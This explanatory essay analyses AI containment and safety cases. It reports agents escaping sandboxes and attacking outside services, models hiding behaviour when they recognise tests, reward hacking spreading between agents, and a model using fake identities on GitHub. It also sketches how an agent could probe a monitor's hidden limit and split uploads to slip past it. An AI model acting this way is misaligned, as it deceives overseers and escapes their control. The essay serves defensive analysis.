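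Much of the criticism of OpenAI's security work comes from the cryptographer Matthew Green. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) writes that a team saw the message board in May and did nothing, and that OpenAI acted only when the package service crashed. He adds that OpenAI then rebuilt the service without repairing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI confirms that on July 19 agents used a recently published operating system flaw to take over machines in its research environment. The agents had already attacked Hugging Face by another route, so that repair would have protected OpenAI but not Hugging Face.

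Other evidence suggests that better engineering would not have been enough. Some of the flaws in the package service were unknown even to its maker, so no patch was available. Closing one route on July 6 barely delayed the agents. Green also thinks the known incidents may be only a small fraction of the total, and lists similar ones at Anthropic and Google. In September, two months after OpenAI began strengthening its defences, it paused training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had contacted a chatbot outside the company.

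Anthropic has moved somewhat towards this view. On September 9 it withdrew part of its July explanation, which had accepted Claude's stated belief that the systems it attacked were simulated. After closer study, Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue. It also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic now describes secure infrastructure as "only one of several necessary layers of defense". The revised account has some credibility because it reflects worse on Anthropic's models than the July account did.

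All the serious incidents happened in tests where developers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. OpenAI reports that its normal product safeguards would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Without such safeguards, the safety argument rested almost entirely on the boundary, which is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend in principle. But their approach requires a boundary with a small trusted base and evidence for each premise, and neither company had built one. The incidents are therefore a good test of the containment two leading companies built in practice, but not of the best containment engineers could build.

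The case for better engineering is strong for tests that can run without outside access. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from the environment, which closes that route even if the service has flaws. If an evaluation needs particular software, copies can be placed inside the sandbox from the start. This is less convenient, and somebody must still verify that no other connection is open.

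That solution is not available for an agent that must use websites, send messages or install whatever software a task needs. Anthropic's October cases suggest that, for these agents, much of the difficulty is deciding what a permitted connection may do, which fixing flaws in the sandbox does not resolve.

These failures bear on the containment argument even if they were ordinary, because the trusted base includes the people who configure a sandbox and answer its alerts as well as the software. At OpenAI and Anthropic, their mistakes lasted for weeks or months, and both companies discovered them partly by luck. OpenAI's agents drew attention by attacking the company's own network, and Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had published what it found.

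## Where does an adaptive or deceptive agent break the argument?

An agent *adapts* when it changes its behaviour in response to a safeguard, such as by trying a different command after a refusal. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July 2026, its agents adapted by finding another way out within two days. *Deception* means causing false beliefs in the people or programs that judge the agent, for example by recording a failed test as a success.

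Neither adaptation nor deception requires human-like motives. Bacteria adapt to antibiotics because the resistant ones survive and multiply, and a harmless hoverfly deceives birds because it looks like a wasp. Similarly, if a grader gives high scores to answers that only look right, training strengthens whatever produced them, whether or not the model has anything like an intention. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic calls some behaviour reckless because the model ignored obvious safety limits, and adds that the word generally implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning.

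Most of the known cases seem to have had mundane aims. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found violations in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, and that these were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at some independent goal. But an agent looking for a shortcut may send exactly the same command as one planning an escape, so a boundary has to withstand both.

### Claims about every behaviour and claims about typical behaviour

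Some safety claims have the form "the probability of harm is at most *b*, whatever strategy the agent uses", where a strategy includes how the agent reacts to refusals. These claims already cover an agent that adapts, because adapting is part of its strategy. Other claims, such as "this monitor misses 1 percent of harmful actions", depend on which actions the testers tried. The 1 percent no longer applies if an agent adapts by attempting different actions.

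| Claim | Does it cover every behaviour? | What an adaptive agent could change |
|---|---|---|
| A program cannot write to another partition's memory | Yes | Nothing, while the hardware works as modelled |
| The agent's payment requests total at most £1,000 a day | Yes | Nothing, while the payment service is the only route to the money |
| A monitor misses 1 percent of harmful actions | No | Which harmful actions it attempts |
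| An agent left its sandbox in 3 percent of tests | No | How it behaves outside tests |
| Nobody has broken this software in ten years | No | How thoroughly somebody searches for flaws |

The first two claims hold against an adaptive agent only while their assumptions are true, and the evidence for those assumptions often comes from typical behaviour. For example, an engineer may believe the payment service is the only route to the money because no agent has found another so far.

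Wan and colleagues' bound has the same weakness. It holds for every generator, as long as the gate's information is reliable enough. In the braking example, the sensor's error exceeded 2 metres at most 0.1 percent of the time. If engineers measured that rate on ordinary drives, an agent that could dirty the sensor might make large errors much more common. The theorem would still be true but would no longer apply to the car. Engineers therefore need to ask whether the agent could make each assumption false, as well as how often it has been false in the past.

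### Agents that look for the weak spot

An agent that chooses its own actions can concentrate on those that monitors are most likely to miss, so a pair of monitors that misses one random action in 400 might miss one in four of these. This undermines enforcement wherever the boundary relies on a fallible monitor, and it also undermines independence if the same actions defeat several monitors. The best countermeasure is to add a limit that applies regardless of how an action looks, such as a cap on total payments.

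An agent can also look for flaws in the boundary's own software. Engineers often trust an operating system or virtual machine because skilled attackers have failed to break it for years. That record shows only that any remaining flaws are hard for those attackers to find, and an agent that searches much faster or costs much less to run may find what they missed.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call Claude Mythos Preview "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A developer who trains an agent to program better may therefore also make it better at breaking sandboxes.

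Years of attacks on a program can leave many of its flaws undiscovered. Firefox had been public for more than 20 years when its maker, Mozilla, used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in it. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla shipped an additional 271 fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average.

Many of the flaws fixed in Firefox had probably existed for years, like the Linux flaw Copy Fail, while skilled people searched the same code. So the extra fixes don't mean that Firefox suddenly got worse.

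The same ability helps defenders, because an agent cannot use a flaw they have fixed. Anthropic gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could repair their software before such models became widely available. It also argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the risk of misuse is much lower if users receive only a patch or an alert, without direct access to the model.

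However, finding a flaw doesn't remove it. At Mozilla, people still decide what to patch, and an agent can use a flaw until somebody installs the patch.

Anyone relying on a sandbox should therefore first search it for flaws with a model at least as capable as the agent, and repeat the search whenever a more capable model comes out. This works best for a small boundary that rarely changes, because defenders have a realistic chance of finding every flaw. In a large operating system, programmers may add new flaws as fast as others remove old ones.

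### Agents that behave differently under test

In November 2026 Anthropic reported tests of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

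A simple calculation shows how much such suspicion could hide. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the tests and never leaves the sandbox in those, but behaves in the others as it would in real use. If it leaves the sandbox in a share *t* of all tests, its rate in real use is:

*t* / (1 − *a*).

With *t* at 3.1 percent, the real rate would be 6.2 percent if the model recognised half the tests, and 31 percent if it recognised nine in ten. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but the 3.1 percent alone cannot rule it out.

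Anthropic has also looked for test awareness inside its models. In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, reviewers found internal signs that the model regarded the situation as a test and that this affected a significant choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 percent. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair because awareness would matter much less if the model behaved the same way regardless.

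Thinking it is in a test can also make a model take more risks, which can be dangerous if the boundary has a hole. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins, and in all of them Claude's instructions described a simulation.

A model might behave well in tests because it is *reward-seeking*, meaning it does what it believes its grader rewards. The grader could be a scoring program in training, an evaluator, or a monitor in everyday use. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because graders usually reward what developers want.

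Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

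| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues instilled these beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a test. GPT-5.5 did suspect one, and chose the users' preferred style of code. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the result is a poor guide to how often released models behave this way, but it shows that ordinary training for capability can increase reward-seeking.

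Test awareness can increase during training too. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about research with OpenAI, reports that it rose from 2 to 20.6 percent between early and late versions of one model. Some alignment training at least doubled test awareness, so training a model to behave well may also make it better at noticing when it is being tested.

Test awareness weakens the case for coverage and independence wherever that case rests on tested agents never having found a way around the boundary. The best countermeasure is to test the boundary separately from the agent. For example, an engineer can check that a network is closed by trying to open connections from inside it, and the result doesn't depend on how the model behaves or what it believes.

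Where the safety argument does rely on the model, more realistic tests help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated a research assistant's work inside an AI laboratory. The four models it tested, including GPT-5, were near chance at telling the simulation from real use. Newer models may do better. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals so they can detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so.

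Realistic tests may not be enough to detect the most serious behaviour. Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before release should not be the main form of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and requiring fresh authorisation at intervals. These measures mainly help against harm that builds slowly enough for somebody to stop it.

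### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can also influence one another, so testing agents one at a time may be a poor guide to how a group behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round in which it submitted work. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to get past the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could submit an honest program that failed, report the problem, or cheat.

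In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. These are results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
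| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The last row is especially important for containment because it shows that a guard can block one agent's action and still leave a record that other agents can use as instructions. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them went on to cheat.

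Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. None of the work was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Some of this gap may have other causes, such as some networks getting problems that were more tempting to cheat on. But an experiment that varied only the record found a direct effect, with one accepted cheat raising cheating from 44 to 96 percent among agents who already knew that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

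The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Vaid tested only programming problems, so it is unclear how readily other kinds of rule-breaking would spread.

Misuse that spreads between agents undermines a containment argument's assumption that they fail independently. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and finds in tests that 7 percent misuse a refund tool when they work alone. It might prepare for about 70 agents misusing the tool. If misuse spread like the cheats in Vaid's teams, a single accepted misuse in a shared record could raise that number to about 940, even if no agents planned anything together.

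The best countermeasure is again a cap on the total across all agents. Companies can also make cheating less likely to spread. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and getting warnings to the team before the system accepts a cheat. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings. Removing refused actions from the shared record seems an obvious next step, but Vaid left that for future research.

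### Agents that learn from refusals

The earlier calculations about repeated attempts assumed that the agent learned nothing from each attempt. An agent that adapts may need far fewer attempts. Suppose a monitor blocks any upload above a secret limit between 1 kilobyte and 1 gigabyte, which gives about a million possible limits in whole kilobytes. If the agent always tries a size in the middle of the remaining range, each result halves the possibilities, so about 20 uploads reveal the limit to the nearest kilobyte. The agent can then send a large file in pieces just small enough to pass.

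An adaptive agent can undermine any rule that works only while the agent doesn't know it. A daily limit on the total amount uploaded holds even if the agent knows exactly what the limit is. So the best countermeasure is to make the important rules work even if the agent knows them, and to limit how many attempts it gets against monitors that can make mistakes.

Companies cannot simply stop an agent the first time one of its actions is refused, because honest agents also need some refusals to correct their mistakes. Refusals gave the agent a reason to do so in Reddy and colleagues' airline tests. A reasonable compromise is to explain refusals that come from exact rules, but give little detail about those from a fallible monitor and pause the agent after a few of them.

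Slowing an attack also gives less protection than it seems to. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, but that they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. If a search that took ten minutes now takes 400, a thousand agents would finish it in 24 seconds if they could divide it evenly.

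### People who can widen the boundary

An agent that cannot break through a boundary may still get somebody to open it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5's ability to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a platform where developers share software.

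On GitHub, a project's maintainers normally decide whether to accept code from strangers, so they are part of the project's boundary. An agent that gives them a false identity is trying to influence that decision. Staff who approve an agent's requests for new permissions have a similar role, and they may be easier to persuade because they want the agent to finish its work.

A deceptive agent is much more likely to gain a permission if many people can each grant it. Suppose 50 employees can each grant an agent a new permission, and each would independently refuse a convincing false request 98 percent of the time. If the agent asks all of them, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 percent. If two particular employees must both agree, the chance falls to 0.04 percent. This second figure would be higher in practice, because a story that convinces one colleague will often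 convince the other.

A boundary is not independent of the agent if the agent can persuade someone to change it. People can also widen the boundary out of carelessness, as when Claude Code's users approved 93 percent of its requests. The best countermeasure against both is to set the most dangerous permissions before the run and let nobody widen them until it ends. A company could, for example, require a new run, with a new review, before giving an agent access to payroll.

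For the remaining permissions, reviewers need evidence that the agent did not write. If an agent reports that the finance director has approved a payment, the reviewer should ask the director. Permissions can also expire, so one mistaken approval doesn't last forever. But weekly expiry creates a new request to review each week, so expiry dates are best kept for the few permissions that could let an agent do serious damage.

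## Can the remaining risk be given a number?

A company that caps its agent's payments at £1,000 a day still can't be certain the cap will hold. The payment service may contain a mistake, or somebody may have left the agent another route to the money. Anyone deciding whether to use the agent would like to know how likely the cap is to fail, and testing is the obvious way to find out.

### What a clean test record shows

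Suppose engineers run an agent 3,000 times and it never causes harm. If the probability that it causes harm in one run is *p*, the probability of *n* harmless runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were one in 1,000, 3,000 harmless runs in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time, so the engineers can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below one in 1,000. In general, the 95 percent upper limit on *p* after *n* harmless runs is about 3/*n*.

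| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million runs at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

Higher confidence in a limit on the failure rate takes more tests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calculates that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they represent real use, and that whoever grades them notices every failure.

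Aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is far too strict to verify by testing. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) proves that a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another *t* hours without one, if nothing else is known about it. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would therefore take a billion hours of testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at around 115,000 years. The limit is still not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

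Fixing faults during the tests helps less and less, because the frequent ones show up first. Koopman's system with 100,000 rare faults was hypothetical, but real systems have rare faults too. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Developers can test software agents much faster than aircraft. By running 100,000 copies at once, they could complete a billion hours of testing in about 14 months. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that when computers make it easy to run huge numbers of tests, other doubts become more important, such as whether the simulated environment is realistic and the grader is correct. A billion hours of testing in an unrealistic environment might reveal very little about the risk in real use.

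Engineers can sometimes accept a weaker claim about reliability. The software channel at Sizewell B was originally allowed at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. According to Bishop and colleagues, regulators accepted one in 1,000, partly because the simpler channel could support a stronger claim. Developers could likewise accept a weaker claim for an AI monitor if they have a payment cap as a backup.

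### Starting with a reason to expect no faults

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this is why aircraft certification works. Engineers examine the design closely enough to be confident that it has no serious faults, and a system without faults won't fail however long it runs. Let *f* be the probability that the system is fault-free, and *q* the probability that it fails on any one demand if it does have faults. Then:

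P(no failure in *n* demands) = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)^*n*.

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. If engineers are 95 percent confident that the system is fault-free, the probability that it never fails is at least 95 percent.

They seldom know *q*, so *conservative Bayesian inference* considers every set of prior beliefs that fits what they do know and uses the one that gives the worst prediction. Suppose *f* is 95 percent and the system has passed *r* tests without a failure. A large *q* would probably have caused a failure during the tests, and a tiny *q* would make later failures unlikely, so the worst value lies in between. Even with that value, the system has a 96.4 percent chance of getting through another 10*r* demands without failing. An observer with no prior information would put the chance at only 9 percent.

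Bloomfield and Rushby use this tenfold gain to plan how a system enters service. After 10,000 hours of testing, a manufacturer might allow 100,000 hours of use in the first year. If nothing fails, that year's record supports more use in the next. Koopman objects that early users bear more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start.

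Nearly all of the 96.4 percent comes from the 95 percent that the engineers started with, so the result is only as reliable as their reasons for that figure. They may have good reasons to start at 95 percent for a small, verified payment service, but not for a large language model with an unknown number of rare defects. In an agent deployment, the method is therefore much more useful for the boundary than for the model inside it.

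### When the agent can recognise a test

If an agent can recognise a test, the assumption that tests represent real use fails. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other (1 − *a*)*n* runs then provide evidence about real use, and the limit becomes about:

3 / ((1 − *a*)*n*).

After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is one in 1,000 if the agent recognises none of the tests and one in 100 if it recognises 90 percent, but there is no limit if it recognises all of them. There is evidence that recent models can recognise tests, so engineers can't assume that the agent recognises none.

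Conservative Bayesian inference has the same problem, because it also uses past behaviour to predict future behaviour. A year without incident is weak evidence that an agent is safe if it has not yet had an opportunity to do serious harm. The assumption of independence may also fail, for example if agents share a message board. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may not be independent.

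Records from real use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they may lack important details. Suppose a guard's log shows four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. The guard is much safer if all four were false alarms than if it let four harmful actions through. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when a log leaves out the type of failure, even an analysis meant to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. False alarms are also hard to identify, because once a guard blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done.

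Companies replace AI models every few months, so a good record may belong to a model they no longer use. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines a similar problem for self-driving cars that move to new conditions. In its example, 200 clean runs in the new conditions gave a worst-case confidence of 84 percent. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old conditions raised this only to about 90 percent, even though the new conditions contained fewer dangerous situations.

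### Doubt about the argument itself

The calculations so far assume that the argument behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain what happens when it might not be. Let X be the harmful event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report normally gives only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose the reported risk is one in a million, and a reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed. If nothing is known about the risk in that case, the reader has to allow for a probability of 1. The upper bound on the total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 percent, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

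| Claimed risk | Doubt about the argument | Bound if a flaw makes harm certain | Risk if a flaw makes harm 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | 10 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |

Even for careful work, a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of being flawed is realistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They also describe a safety report on a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which used Earth's survival of natural collisions as evidence of safety. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed that this argument was flawed, because people could only observe a planet that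 had survived. The corrected risk estimate was still extremely low.

One objection is that a flawed argument might just as well have overestimated the risk. That is true in general, but when the claimed risk is one in a million, the true risk could be much higher and only very slightly lower. Another objection is that no argument is free of doubt, so every risk would be unacceptable. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can cover some of the cases in which the first fails. A later report on the Large Hadron Collider did this with three separate arguments about black holes.

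Clean tests can also reduce the doubt. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Bishop and colleagues calculate that the worst-case failure probability is 1.05 percent before any testing and 0.057 percent after 50 clean tests. It falls because a system that failed often would probably have failed at least one test. But this works only for flaws that the tests could expose. If a gap in a boundary matters only when an agent looks for it, 50 ordinary payments provide little evidence about whether the gap exists.

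### A risk budget for one agent

The earlier payment agent has a £200,000 account, a £1,000 daily cap and a two-day hold. If staff reliably find any fraud within a week, fraudulent payments can cost the company at most £5,000.

That limit follows if all five premises hold, so the probability of exceeding it is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. If *d*₁ to *d*₅ are an assessor's doubts about the premises:

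P(loss exceeds the limit) ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + *d*₄ + *d*₅.

The table gives invented but plausible doubts for two versions of the claim. The broad version is that nothing the agent does can cost the company more than £5,000. The narrow version covers only losses from payments.

| Premise | How it could be false | Broad claim | Narrow claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The agent finds a login for another account | 2% | 2% |
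| Enforcement | The payment service miscounts | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Adequacy | The cap and the hold do not prevent the loss in question | 5% | 0.5% |
| Independence | The agent persuades staff to raise the cap | 1% | 1% |
| Recovery | Staff cannot cancel held payments in time | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total | | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Adequacy accounts for most of the total for the broad claim because the agent can do expensive damage without paying anyone, such as by sending the customer list to a stranger or agreeing to a bad contract by email. A perfect proof of the payment service would reduce the total only from 8.6 to 8.5 percent. Restricting the claim to payments more than halves the total, but it doesn't make the agent any safer, because the company has only stopped claiming that the cap protects it against other losses.

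Coverage then becomes the largest term, and the company can reduce that risk itself. If moving the agent to a separate computer with no other logins cut the doubt about coverage to 0.5 percent, the total would fall to 2.6 percent. The original 2 percent for coverage may well be too low, since both OpenAI and Anthropic overlooked open connections for weeks or months.

The doubts can be added even if they are not independent. If they overlap, the probability that at least one premise is false may be lower than the sum, but it cannot be lower than the largest doubt, which is 5 percent for the broad claim.

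A false premise doesn't always lead to a loss. An ordinary program might run for years without touching an unused login. If only one gap in ten led to an excessive loss, the broad total would fall from 8.6 percent to 0.86 percent. But an agent that searches for gaps could make a loss close to certain once a gap exists, so 8.6 percent is the safer figure for that kind of agent.

### Why a cap needs a second cap

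The budget gives the probability that the loss exceeds £5,000, but not how large the loss could be. Suppose the doubt is 2.6 percent and a false premise could, at worst, let the agent empty the £200,000 account. Once the agent starts making fraudulent payments, the expected loss is at most 0.974 × £5,000 + 0.026 × £200,000, or about £10,070, more than half of which comes from the 2.6 percent doubt.

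Keeping only £50,000 in the account would reduce the expected loss to about £6,170, even if the payment service were no more reliable. The balance is a second limit on severity that still helps when the first fails. But if the agent found a login for another account, the balance of this one would no longer limit the loss.

Neither limit applies to other kinds of harm. A spending cap can't bound the damage from a leaked medical record, and there may be no agreed way to add that damage to financial losses. Each serious kind of harm therefore needs its own limit on severity or, failing that, evidence that it will be rare enough.

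How rare a failure must be depends on how bad the harm could be. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that existential risks might call for a failure rate of about one in a trillion. An argument with 1 percent doubt falls far short of supporting that rate. Feakins and colleagues note that if the severity of a catastrophe is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. British safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that developers must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That rule is workable for factories, but it is much harder to apply when nobody can agree on the probability of a catastrophe or the value of preventing it.

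### Bounding harm when nobody knows the right theory

Some harms have no cap, so a guard has to predict whether an action will cause them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how such a guard could allow for its uncertainty about how the world works. The paper compares the guard to a committee of wise people, each with a different theory that fits the evidence. One of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee follows the average prediction, it may overrule the only member who correctly expects a disaster. The committee is safer if any member with a plausible theory can veto the action.

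To make this exact, the guard gives every theory a starting weight and adjusts the weights as observations arrive, using the rules of probability. It then ranks the theories by weight. A theory stays on the shortlist if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Let *w* be the true theory's starting weight, and δ the probability of error that the designers will accept. The theorem is that if α is less than δ × *w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step:

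true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted by any shortlisted theory.

The proof works because the observations come from the true theory and so seldom count heavily against it. The probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ × *w* is at most δ. If it never falls that low, it stays above α, which is enough to keep the theory on the shortlist because all the weights add up to 1. The highest prediction on the shortlist is then at least as high as the true theory's.

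Suppose *w* is 2 percent and δ is 5 percent, so α has to be below 0.001. With α at 0.0009, the guard considers a payment under three theories:

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has changed banks | 90% | 0.1% |
| The supplier has made a mistake | 9.9% | 1% |
| A thief controls the supplier's email | 0.1% | 60% |

The weighted average is about 0.25 percent, so a guard that allows risks up to 1 percent would approve the payment. But the thief theory barely stays on the shortlist, which raises the bound to 60 percent, so the cautious guard refuses the payment.

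Bengio and colleagues tested guards of this kind in a simple game with ten possible actions, where too high a reward caused an explosion. The guard prevented most explosions when α was close to 0, but it also rejected almost every action. When α was close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guard that used the average prediction. So the theorem offers a stronger guarantee than averaging does, but the test results give little reason to expect a better compromise between safety and usefulness.

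The bound also applies to each action separately, so the total risk still grows with the number of actions.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is among those the guard considers and has a starting weight above zero. There may be infinitely many theories, but it must be possible to list them one by one. Harm must be an event that either happens or doesn't, and every theory must give it a probability. In practice, a neural network would probably have to estimate the weights, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to make sure that the agent has not learned to exploit the network's mistakes.

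The agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The theories "harm happened" and "the record shows harm" make the same predictions until the record is wrong, so no earlier observation can tell them apart. A small enough α keeps both on the shortlist. If tampering is a harm under the true theory, the guard can try to prevent the first instance of it.

The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects to the first assumption. Knowing that the true theory is on the list would require checking that the list includes a world model that is accurate wherever harm is possible. In an open-ended setting, that check is very close to the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The post does not dispute the theorem, and it acknowledges that Bengio and colleagues state the assumption openly.

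This objection is strong for an agent that can do almost anything, but weaker for one that can only request payments, because people know a lot about how payments go wrong. The post's claim that there is no fallback is slightly too strong. Bengio and colleagues note that when observations are independent, the weights can still settle on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary payments very well and still be wrong about theft, so being close to the truth overall does not restore the bound on harm.

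A containment argument has a similar difficulty with coverage and adequacy, but engineers can sometimes avoid it by removing a route altogether.

### Containment as one part of a safety case

A safety case can combine containment with other kinds of argument. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four:

- *Inability*: the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
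- *Control*: it could not cause one with the control measures in place.
- *Trustworthiness*: it could cause great harm but behaves well.
- *Deference*: credible AI advisers judge that the AI systems are safe.

They order these arguments by how powerful the AI is, from least to most. Containment is a control argument, so it matters most when a model is too capable for an inability argument but there is not yet enough evidence for a trustworthiness argument. For the payment agent, a company might use containment to limit payment losses, and use evidence about the model's behaviour to argue that misleading emails will be rare.

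Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, criticise AI researchers for building safety cases around catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues define as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model's having learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold. They recommend that developers keep a log of every hazard, remove those they can and reduce the rest, and that a named person or organisation then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Habli and other York engineers have proposed the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), which covers the whole system in its setting and treats safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness.

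This criticism applies to the budget above, where the 5 percent doubt about adequacy stands for harms that nobody has yet examined. A hazard log would break that figure down into specific harms that somebody could prevent. The total would probably become more credible, even if it did not get smaller.

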